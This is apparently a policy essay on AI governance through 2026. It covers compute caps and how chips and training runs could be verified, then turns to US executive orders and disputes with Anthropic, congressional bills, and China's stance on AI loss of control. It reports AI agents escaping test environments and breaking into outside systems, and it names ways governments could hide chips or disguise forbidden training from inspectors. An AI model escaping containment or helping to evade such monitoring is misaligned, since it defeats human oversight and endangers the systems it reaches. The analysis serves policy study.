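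These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. A government could put its chips in an aluminium smelter, which already has heavy power lines, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every smelter. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though one at the upper end would be hard to hide.

The most serious technical objection to a low cap is that a secret site with 1,000 H100s could pass MIRI's limit in 12 days, and satellites would probably not find it. Defenders can reply that the problem should shrink with time. AI chips usually last only a few years, so if inspectors tracked all new ones, a hidden stock would wear out and its owner could not replace it. The danger would be greatest in the first years of a treaty, and it would grow if governments began to hide chips before signing. They have more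 reason to do so the longer they discuss a treaty without agreeing on one.

### Checking what the chips compute

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted use, such as answering customers' questions. In Shavit's design, each chip's built-in software would regularly save a copy of the model's weights and compute a short code, or fingerprint, from it. The developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from randomly chosen chips, then use the record to repeat parts of the training and check whether the fingerprints matched.

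Inspectors can catch a large violation by checking a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 100 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 29,000 is 0.971¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the run needs only 2,900 chips, the chance of missing it rises to about 75%, and inspectors would have to examine 1,000 chips to lower it to about 5%. The calculation assumes that the fingerprints are trustworthy and that the country has declared all its chips.

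Shavit left the design of a secure and efficient protocol to later research, which was still needed in 2026. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware methods. The table lists the main ones.

| Method | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' records, power meters, customs data, visits by inspectors | Usable now |
| Programs that recognise AI training from power and network use | Usable where operators co-operate; nobody has tested them properly against evasion |
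| Locating chips by signal delay, a register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers | Need engineering but no new science |
| Counters on chips, proof of training, built-in off-switches | Need research; no working prototypes |
| Locks that several governments must open before a large run | A concept only |

Programs that recognise training reached 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but a developer who wanted to cheat could disguise training as other work. A simpler method is to slow the connections between chips. With current algorithms, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so inspectors could fit slow cables that leave the chips able to do little except run finished models for customers. This method is becoming less effective, since start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

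Newer designs are meant to work without trusted chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to collect evidence from the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so that two rivals would not need a processor they both trust. Like most work in this field, it covers only declared clusters.

Until such methods mature, Scher and colleagues would station inspectors permanently at the large sites, with cameras, power meters and the right to rerun a sample of the declared work. If the inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off. This is expensive, but similar monitoring already exists in the nuclear industry. The United States keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power station, and the IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide. Military and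 intelligence data centres would be the hardest to check. Under the draft, inspectors would have less physical access to them and more of the monitoring would be automatic, but much of the equipment for this does not exist yet.

### Devices built into chips

Checks built into chips could remove the need to station inspectors on site. The check closest to being ready for use verifies a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must go there and back, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds must be less than 600 kilometres away, whatever its owner claims. A few dozen servers could cover the world, and Ansari cites an estimate that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. It would help detect smuggling but would not show what the chip was being used for.

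An off-switch would be more powerful. In a design by James Petrie, thousands of small circuits on each chip would check for a licence that expires unless an authority renews it. Ten thousand of these circuits, at about 40,000 transistors each, would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors. In a version that RAND studied, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1% of its normal speed.

Nobody has built a chip with such a device. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to become widespread. If work began in 2026, the chips would therefore become widespread between about 2031 and 2034. By then more countries may make advanced chips, and some could leave the devices out. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful and think engineers could fit controls to existing chips within one or two years of finishing a design, provided inspectors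 already knew where the chips were.

A determined government that has the chips could probably defeat any such device eventually. Ansari argues that a treaty needs only devices that reveal tampering, like the IAEA's seals on nuclear material, rather than devices that cannot be defeated. This is a sensible standard, but it is useful only if inspectors return before the government has benefited from the tampering.

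### Surprise inspections and informants

MIRI's draft lets a member ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors could search people and vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Each country would accept up to 20 such visits a year, slightly more than the 18 under New START.

The procedure has a major weakness, because a surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council. The United States or China could therefore veto any inspection on its own territory. Baruch had tried to remove this kind of veto in 1946. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections, has a better rule, under which a requested inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The United States and China might refuse to sign without a veto, but a veto would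 protect the two countries most able to cheat.

Scher and colleagues hope that insiders will report secret projects that inspectors cannot detect. Such a project needs researchers, suppliers and cooling installers, and some of them may be frightened of what they are building. The draft would void contracts that forbid them to speak, and member states would offer them and their families asylum. The NPT does not protect informants in this way. The promise of asylum would probably work better in an open society than at a guarded military site, where the state can watch employees and their relatives.

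### Enforcement and breakout

Even perfect detection would not settle how to respond to a violation. North Korea built nuclear weapons even after its programme was exposed, and the United States and China are far harder to punish. Sanctions on either would hurt other countries too, and an attack could start a nuclear war. The threat behind MIRI's agreement is therefore no more credible than the threat behind MAIM. The treaty would, however, provide better evidence for acting on that threat, since a training run of 10²⁵ operations is a clearer offence than a suspicious-looking data centre.

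The larger problem is how quickly a government could break the limit. The IAEA aims to detect missing plutonium within a month, but a declared AI site with 100,000 H100s could pass MIRI's cap in under three hours after its government expelled the inspectors. The cap is deliberately set far below the level Scher and colleagues consider dangerous with 2025 algorithms, so the other side would have longer than that to respond, but nobody knows how much longer.

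Scher and colleagues considered having governments destroy the chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the treaty might then need ten years or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they believe close monitoring and a firm response would be enough. They also mention that the two governments could take milder steps, either placing off-switches in each other's data centres or putting the most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if a member left the treaty. Either step would lengthen the warning time, but it would also give a foreign government power over computers that hospitals and banks may depend on.

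### Concentrated power

A treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence would give some people or governments a great deal of authority. MAGIC's staff would control the only advanced AI in the world. MIRI's draft would let two governments decide which training methods are legal and let officials monitor where researchers work. States that refused to join would lose their supply of AI chips and could face attack if they tried to build superintelligence, whereas the NPT allows states to stay outside.

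Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse. They expect that a private company would then build superintelligence, perhaps with a government's help, and leave between one and ten people in control of it. They propose limiting officials' powers to narrow purposes, and they point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some nuclear research secret. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is close and would obey whoever owns it. For someone who expects slower progress, the treaty would mean permanent surveillance of a large industry to prevent something that may not happen for decades.

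Sharing control among several governments would reduce the danger. Some designs would block a large training run until all or most of a group of states had approved it with electronic signatures, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. Ansari found no prototype and no settled answer to who should hold the keys or what should happen when a government does not reply.

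## 2026: the United States treats frontier models as a security matter

The US government changed its policy because of what new models could do to computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos but did not release it publicly, saying it was too great a threat to cybersecurity. That month a preview version became the first model to defeat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network. By December two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest network in every completed attempt, without human help but with their safeguards switched off, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

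Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, discussed how Mythos had changed the Trump administration's attitude to AI risk. By early May officials were reportedly planning to vet frontier models before release.

Before 2026, Washington had treated AI mainly as an industry to help. In January 2025 President Trump made "global AI dominance" official policy and asked for a plan within 180 days, according to the Federal Register (2025). The AI Action Plan followed in July. Its three pillars were faster innovation, more infrastructure and leadership in AI diplomacy. It compared the contest to the space race, not the race to build the atomic bomb. It asked government testers to look for national security risks in frontier models, but it also encouraged companies to publish open-weight models, which suggests that it did not treat them as weapons. The White House's *President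 Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later described the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations".

In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Trump accused his predecessor of an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Officials spoke of national security throughout this period, but they mostly meant that the country would be safer if its AI companies grew faster.

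### The order of 2 June 2026

The administration's first attempt at a review system collapsed on 21 May, when the White House called off the signing of an executive order about three hours before the ceremony. Some company heads were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning. Some in the industry feared that voluntary review would become a licensing system and cost the United States its lead over China. Trump said publicly that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Others in his coalition wanted more regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly favoured the order, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had asked for compulsory testing.

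Trump signed a nearly identical order twelve days later. The final version gave the government 30 days with a new model before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, helps develop classified tests of how well models can attack and defend computer systems. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies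 that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

This threshold is based on a model's abilities, whereas those in the diffusion rule and the draft treaties are based on the compute used in training. It can therefore catch a model that better algorithms have made dangerous on little compute. But the NSA can test a model only after it exists. Its tests also cover only cyber abilities, so they would miss a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking. Because the tests are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible. Groves's control of secret information caused a similar problem in the 1940s, though the NSA may share its assessments with developers.

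Most of the order concerns defence. Trump told agencies to secure their own networks and to offer better tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury would lead a clearinghouse where companies and officials could find software flaws and distribute repairs. Early access helps defenders in a way it would not have with the atomic bomb, because a bank that has a month with a powerful hacking model can fix its systems before criminals get a similar one.

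Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) called the scheme voluntary in form but noted how much administrative machinery it created. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already signed agreements with developers to test models before release, but the June order gave the central decision to an intelligence agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the order's approach to the treatment of lasers and sensors, technologies with civilian and military uses that many governments place under export controls. This more modest comparison fits the order better than the comparison to the atomic bomb.

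### The June memorandum and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 5 June Trump signed a second document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, about the government's own use of AI. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly, buy from several suppliers and build high-security computing centres. He also asked for a new directive on autonomy in weapons and a reserve of outside experts. The White House promised in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* that the security agencies would never use AI for unlawful surveillance of Americans and that commanders would remain accountable.

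One instruction requires agencies to make sure that no company can, without prior approval, disable, weaken or change an AI system that American forces depend on. It probably came from a quarrel that had begun that winter.

The Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use its AI suppliers' models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The designation required the armed forces to stop using Anthropic's models and barred defence contractors from using them on government contracts. Congress wrote such powers mainly to keep military systems free of equipment that an enemy might have sabotaged.

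The government argued that Congress, the courts and elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a supplier should not add its own rules. It also argued that a company able to influence its model could affect a military operation. An AI developer trains the model's behaviour and may keep updating the model after delivery, whereas a shell manufacturer has no such influence once its shells are delivered.

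Anthropic's supporters answer that "lawful" is too weak a limit, because the law did not anticipate AI. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that the government generally needs a warrant to tap an American's phone, but can often acquire data about people in other ways. Few agencies ever had enough staff to read such data on everyone, but AI could do the reading. Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for its public views.

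The principle that elected officials decide is strong, but it is a better argument for buying from another supplier than for the designation. The Pentagon had other suppliers. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks.

American courts have so far issued conflicting rulings on the designations of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, and the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).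 The majority's reasoning could apply to other developers, since they can all influence the models they train.

No contractor could have started such a dispute over the atomic bomb, because the government owned the plants and the fissile material. Anthropic owns its model weights, employs the people who know how to build the next model, and sells mostly to customers outside the government. The Pentagon could threaten to stop buying, but the company could survive that, sue the government and win at least one of its cases.

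The government's threats also contradicted each other. The Pentagon had threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models under the Defense Production Act, which would have implied that the country could not manage without them, but the designation implied that the armed forces should not use them. In 2026 the government gave up some of the most capable models in the world while ordinary businesses went on using them, whereas in the 1940s it had kept the bomb for itself and tried to deny it to everyone else.

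### The export order of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming compulsory licences, the Commerce Department used a stronger means of control. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards to block the most dangerous cyber abilities. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company to suspend exports of both models and bar all foreign nationals from using them. He feared that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, and that someone might use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

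The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company argued that it had to switch both models off for everyone, and did so that evening. The same rule would have excluded Enrico Fermi, an Italian citizen until 1944, from most of the Manhattan Project.

Officials told Anthropic that they had acted after learning of a way round Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the technique unlocked Mythos's abilities in only one specific case, and that other public models could provide similar help, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such ban. It thought that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.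 Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

For eighteen days, the United States treated a finished commercial model much like a weapon. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited this by describing its product as a munition in its publicity. Ball could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security. He pointed out that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping British users away from American models. This is hard to reconcile with a consistent policy of non-proliferation, since China could use the chips to build models of its own.

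The ban took effect within hours only because Anthropic controlled access to the models. A similar order would not work on open-weight models, which the government had spent the previous year encouraging companies to release.

### "Super Intelligence" and the companies' accord

In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "superior intelligence" and "super intelligence", which won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order mentions no consultation other than the poll. Existing laws,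 contracts and grants keep the old term.

The order did not change which systems the law covers. For now, SI has the same legal definition as AI, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That includes software that recommends films. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to draft a new definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. The law firm Wiley warned in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* that federal terms might come to differ from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' own rules.

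The new name also makes the security debate harder to follow because, as Croxton (2026) notes in *'Super Intelligence'*, it reuses an existing term of art. A senator who wants to ban superintelligence and an official who wants to spread Super Intelligence through the government may now appear to disagree about the same systems, although they mean very different ones.

On the same day Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and several of them had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems without permission during tests. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

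1. Staff monitor each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure it does not break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

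Banks and listed companies use a similar structure to control financial risk. It can work well when an auditor knows what to look for and a regulator can punish a firm that ignores the findings. Under the accord, however, the reports go to the company's own board, whereas IAEA inspectors do not report to the operators they inspect. The accord also creates no legal duty. Researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is well aligned, so the auditor's task is harder than checking accounts.

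Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". The signatories promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and accepted that laws might eventually make sense. Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

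Five days later Trump gave the intelligence services a more central role in policy by announcing a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By the autumn the administration was treating AI as both an industry and a weapon. Companies policed their own products, while security officials led the government's work on AI.

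### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress and companies have proposed several ways to replace these arrangements with law.

| Proposal | Stage | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act | Introduced in 2025 | Compulsory evaluation of certain models before deployment |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft, 2026 | Rules on transparency and assessment; security testing of frontier models |
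| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October 2026 | Outside evaluation; the government may block a model if it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September 2026 | Ban on superintelligence and its "precursors"; pause in advanced development |

A bipartisan draft that Pillsbury described in June, apparently the Great American Act, would also temporarily suspend some state AI laws. California and New York have passed their own laws on frontier models, and companies would prefer a single national standard. The risk is that Congress would replace the only binding rules in the country with weaker ones. Anthropic's draft met the same objection, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates also complained that evaluators would need no licence and that the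 government would have to prove an imminent catastrophe before acting. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further than the others. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill comes closest to treating AI as a weapon nobody should build. Sanders's earlier plan to take half the shares of the largest AI companies treated AI as an industry whose profits the public should share.

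Supporters of a ban can argue that a government must act before superintelligence exists, because it may be unable to do so afterwards. The bill's list of precursors would allow early action, but it is also the bill's weak point. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. An American ban would also leave China free to continue unless the two countries agreed on limits. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban is closer to what worries many researchers, but Congress would still have to distinguish AI that builds better AI from the ordinary programming and research that AI already does for its developers.

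### Voluntary review or law

Voluntary arrangements have advantages while officials are still learning how to test models. The government can change a test without waiting for Congress, and it depends on developers to explain systems that few outsiders understand. Delays from review also put a company at a disadvantage. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, accept that a company that submits its model will release it later than a competitor that does not.

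The government's capacity to review models is also limited. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. At that rate, about six models would have been under examination at any one time with a 90-day review, and about two with a 30-day review. A 30-day review may therefore be more practical as well as more popular with industry, though officials could miss abilities that take longer to find.

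The main weakness is that a developer can refuse. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if large developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if 30 days is too short. The company most likely to decline may be one that has fallen behind and cannot accept the delay, or one that already suspects what the testers will find. Self-policing relies on executives to act on internal safety warnings, but on the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

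Some opponents of the June order instead feared that its voluntary scheme would gradually become compulsory. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) also said that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. But the export order of 12 June shows that the government can compel developers without any licensing law. Because the Commerce Department can shut down a company's best model in an evening, the company is not entirely free to refuse a request from the NSA.

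For this reason, the choice between voluntary review and state control is partly a false one. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that without settled rules, officials will bargain with each company in private and then overreact when a serious attack happens. Events two weeks after they wrote strongly supported this argument. While objecting to the ban, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Such a law could specify what evidence officials need, how long they may hold a model back and where a developer can appeal. It would also apply to companies that never volunteered for review.

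## 2023 to 2026: China's framing of AI

Chinese leaders have described AI more consistently than American leaders have. The State Council called it a strategic technology in 2017, and officials still use the phrase. They mean that AI will help determine which countries lead in industry and science, and that China should put it to use as widely as possible. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his July 2026 keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping placed AI in a line of inventions running from the steam engine through electricity to the internet, and did not mention nuclear weapons.

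Writers in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Communist Party's leading theory journal, present AI as strategically important to China. Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a government institute for communications technology, reported there that Xi considers faster AI development a strategic question for the country. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era*, call AI the core engine of a new technological revolution and place China in the first tier. In April 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described military AI in the journal as a key front in great-power rivalry, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

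China's main policy for spreading AI is AI Plus, which the State Council published in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The council wants adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes AI Plus as an umbrella strategy for diffusion, with no single fund or technology project behind it. It is almost the reverse of a Manhattan Project, which would concentrate people and money on one goal. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues the policy.

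China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). That is three times the 2017 plan's target for 2025 and more than its target for 2030. The comparison is loose, since officials may now count more companies as part of the industry, but it helps explain why Beijing sees little reason to change course.

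### Two bombs, one satellite

China has its own nuclear precedent in the programme it calls "two bombs, one satellite", which produced an atomic bomb in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and a satellite in 1970. The programme also produced missiles, which the Chinese word translated as "bomb" also covers. The Soviet Union helped at first, but in June 1959 it refused to hand over a sample bomb, and a year later it withdrew its experts. Chinese engineers code-named their first bomb 596, after the month of the refusal.

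Some Chinese scientists have applied the phrase directly to AI. In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed to the country's top political advisory body that China give general AI the status the bombs and satellite once had. Senior leaders usually make a looser connection. They praise the programme's "spirit" when urging scientists to be self-reliant, and speak of a "new whole-nation system", an updated form of the state mobilisation that built the bomb. In a September 2026 essay, translated by Cowhig, Chen called on China to use this system for AI. But Xi mentioned neither the bomb nor the satellite in his July speech, and there is little evidence that top leaders regard AI itself as a second bomb.

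Americans cite the Manhattan Project for its speed, its scale and the danger of what it made, while Chinese officials treat China's own bomb programme mainly as an example of what a poor country can do after a foreign power cuts it off. That example fits chips better than AI models. In its October 2025 recommendations for the five-year plan, the Party's Central Committee called for using the whole-nation system and "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies.

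Chinese engineers know, as they did in 1960, that the technology can be built because foreigners have already built it. However, a few dozen bombs were enough to change China's position, and a state can order those more easily than it can order a chip industry that makes millions of processors a year at a tolerable cost.

### Who has learned from the Manhattan Project

Burnham and Fixler (2025) argue in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* that Americans misread the history of the Manhattan Project. Both work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. They write that the bomb came out of decades of open science, government spending on basic research and openness to foreign talent, and that a three-year crash program alone could not have produced it. They think China is now applying these lessons while the United States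 risks forgetting them.

Burnham and Fixler's argument about talent is well supported. Refugees from Europe were essential to the Manhattan Project, whereas the June 2026 export order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's own models. Their argument about money is less convincing. Universities and private foundations paid for most American physics before the war, and steady federal funding was largely a result of the wartime effort. The phrase "endless frontier", which Burnham and Fixler use for the American approach, comes from a report that Vannevar Bush wrote in July 1945, after the government had seen what wartime science could do.

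The Manhattan Project's spending suggests that it succeeded largely by building industrial capacity on a scale no other country could afford, since most of the money went on plants to produce fissile material. By that measure the United States is well ahead of China in AI, because Nvidia's output of AI chips is far larger than Huawei's. China has a good claim to steadier support for science. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places its AI policy in a long history of treating science as a main means of development and state-building, whereas the White House tried this year to cut the Energy Department's Office of Science.

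### Giving the models away

China's leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models, and Xi endorsed open source again in July. Part of the motive is influence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that China has a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology while the United States offers few cheap open alternatives. The Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng, in *China’s AI Strategy*, compares the approach to Mao's tactic of encircling the cities from the countryside, with foreign developers and poorer countries as the countryside. In September Xi proposed an open-source AI community to the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to InternetUA's *ШІ загрожує безпеці Китаю* (2026).

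Beijing's encouragement of companies to release finished models suggests that it does not see current AI as a nuclear-scale weapon, though it could still believe that future models will be that dangerous. There are also signs of pressure on the policy. Schaefer notes that training costs are pushing companies towards closed models they can charge for, and that releasing weights becomes riskier as models grow more powerful. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed restrictions in a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies mentions media reports that China may limit access to its open models, but she cannot tell whether the reason is safety or a fear of leaking know-how.

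Open weights also helped defenders that summer. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate because the more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

### Warnings about loss of control

Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In it, China asked governments to keep AI under human control, test systems according to their level of risk, and discuss a UN institution for governing AI. China also objected to exclusive groups and to barriers that keep other countries from developing the technology. Its statements since then have nearly always combined calls for AI safety and governance with objections to excluding other countries.

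Regulators then described the danger more specifically. In September 2024 a safety framework issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, included a scenario in which future AI acquires resources, copies itself, develops self-awareness and competes with people for control. A year later the regulator added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. In May 2026 it and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers have to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

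In his July speech, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which may mean faults in the models and harms from their use, respectively. Arcesati warns that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, the French analyst Puel (2026) goes further and treats China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the Party's need to preserve its own control.

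Chen's September essay supports Puel. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the security minister warned that hostile forces could use AI to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale, directly threatening China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also raised cyberattacks, foreign spying, leaks through foreign AI products, restrictions on technology, and algorithms that may influence the outcome of battles. He named Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model as risks to critical infrastructure. His remedies included a national platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews, faster legislation and more research on chips. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that he did not mention human extinction.

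Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thinks Beijing's tone changed because its models caught up. While they lagged, officials saw no urgent danger from the underlying models and regulated how companies used them. Now China wants to lead, which in her view means it has to address other countries' concerns. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic, and notes that China still makes only modest demands of large-model developers.

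The 2024 framework is some evidence of sincerity, since regulators wrote it almost two years before Xi's speech gave them a world audience. In the essay, a minister whose job is to protect the Party ranks widespread rumours above rogue AI as a threat. Different parts of one government can genuinely hold both fears.

### The Qiushi article of November 2026

On 16 November *Qiushi* published the starkest official warning so far. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints ("已有脱离人类约束的迹象"). According to the article, in an intelligence explosion ("智能爆发") AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there might even be major safety risks that threaten human survival ("威胁人类生存的重大安全风险").

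The translation matters a little. Chinese writers on AI more often use another term, 智能爆炸, for what Western writers call an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some Chinese readers understand the *Qiushi* phrase as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The *Qiushi* article does not define the phrase, but elsewhere Qing Yuan describes advanced agents as showing signs of continuous self-evolution, which favours the stronger reading. The words about human survival are clear under either reading.

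The proposals are much milder than the warning. Qing Yuan called for safety red lines but did not say where they should be. Qing Yuan also urged countries to share tools for detecting risks and deepfakes, help poorer states with computing power and training, and respect each government's right to choose its own rules. Because broad agreement is unlikely soon, the article recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It does not suggest a pause, a limit on compute, a licence for large training runs or any kind of inspection. Qing Yuan also wrote that AI differs from every existing technology, so there is no mature model of governance to copy. That would rule out at least a direct imitation of the IAEA for AI.

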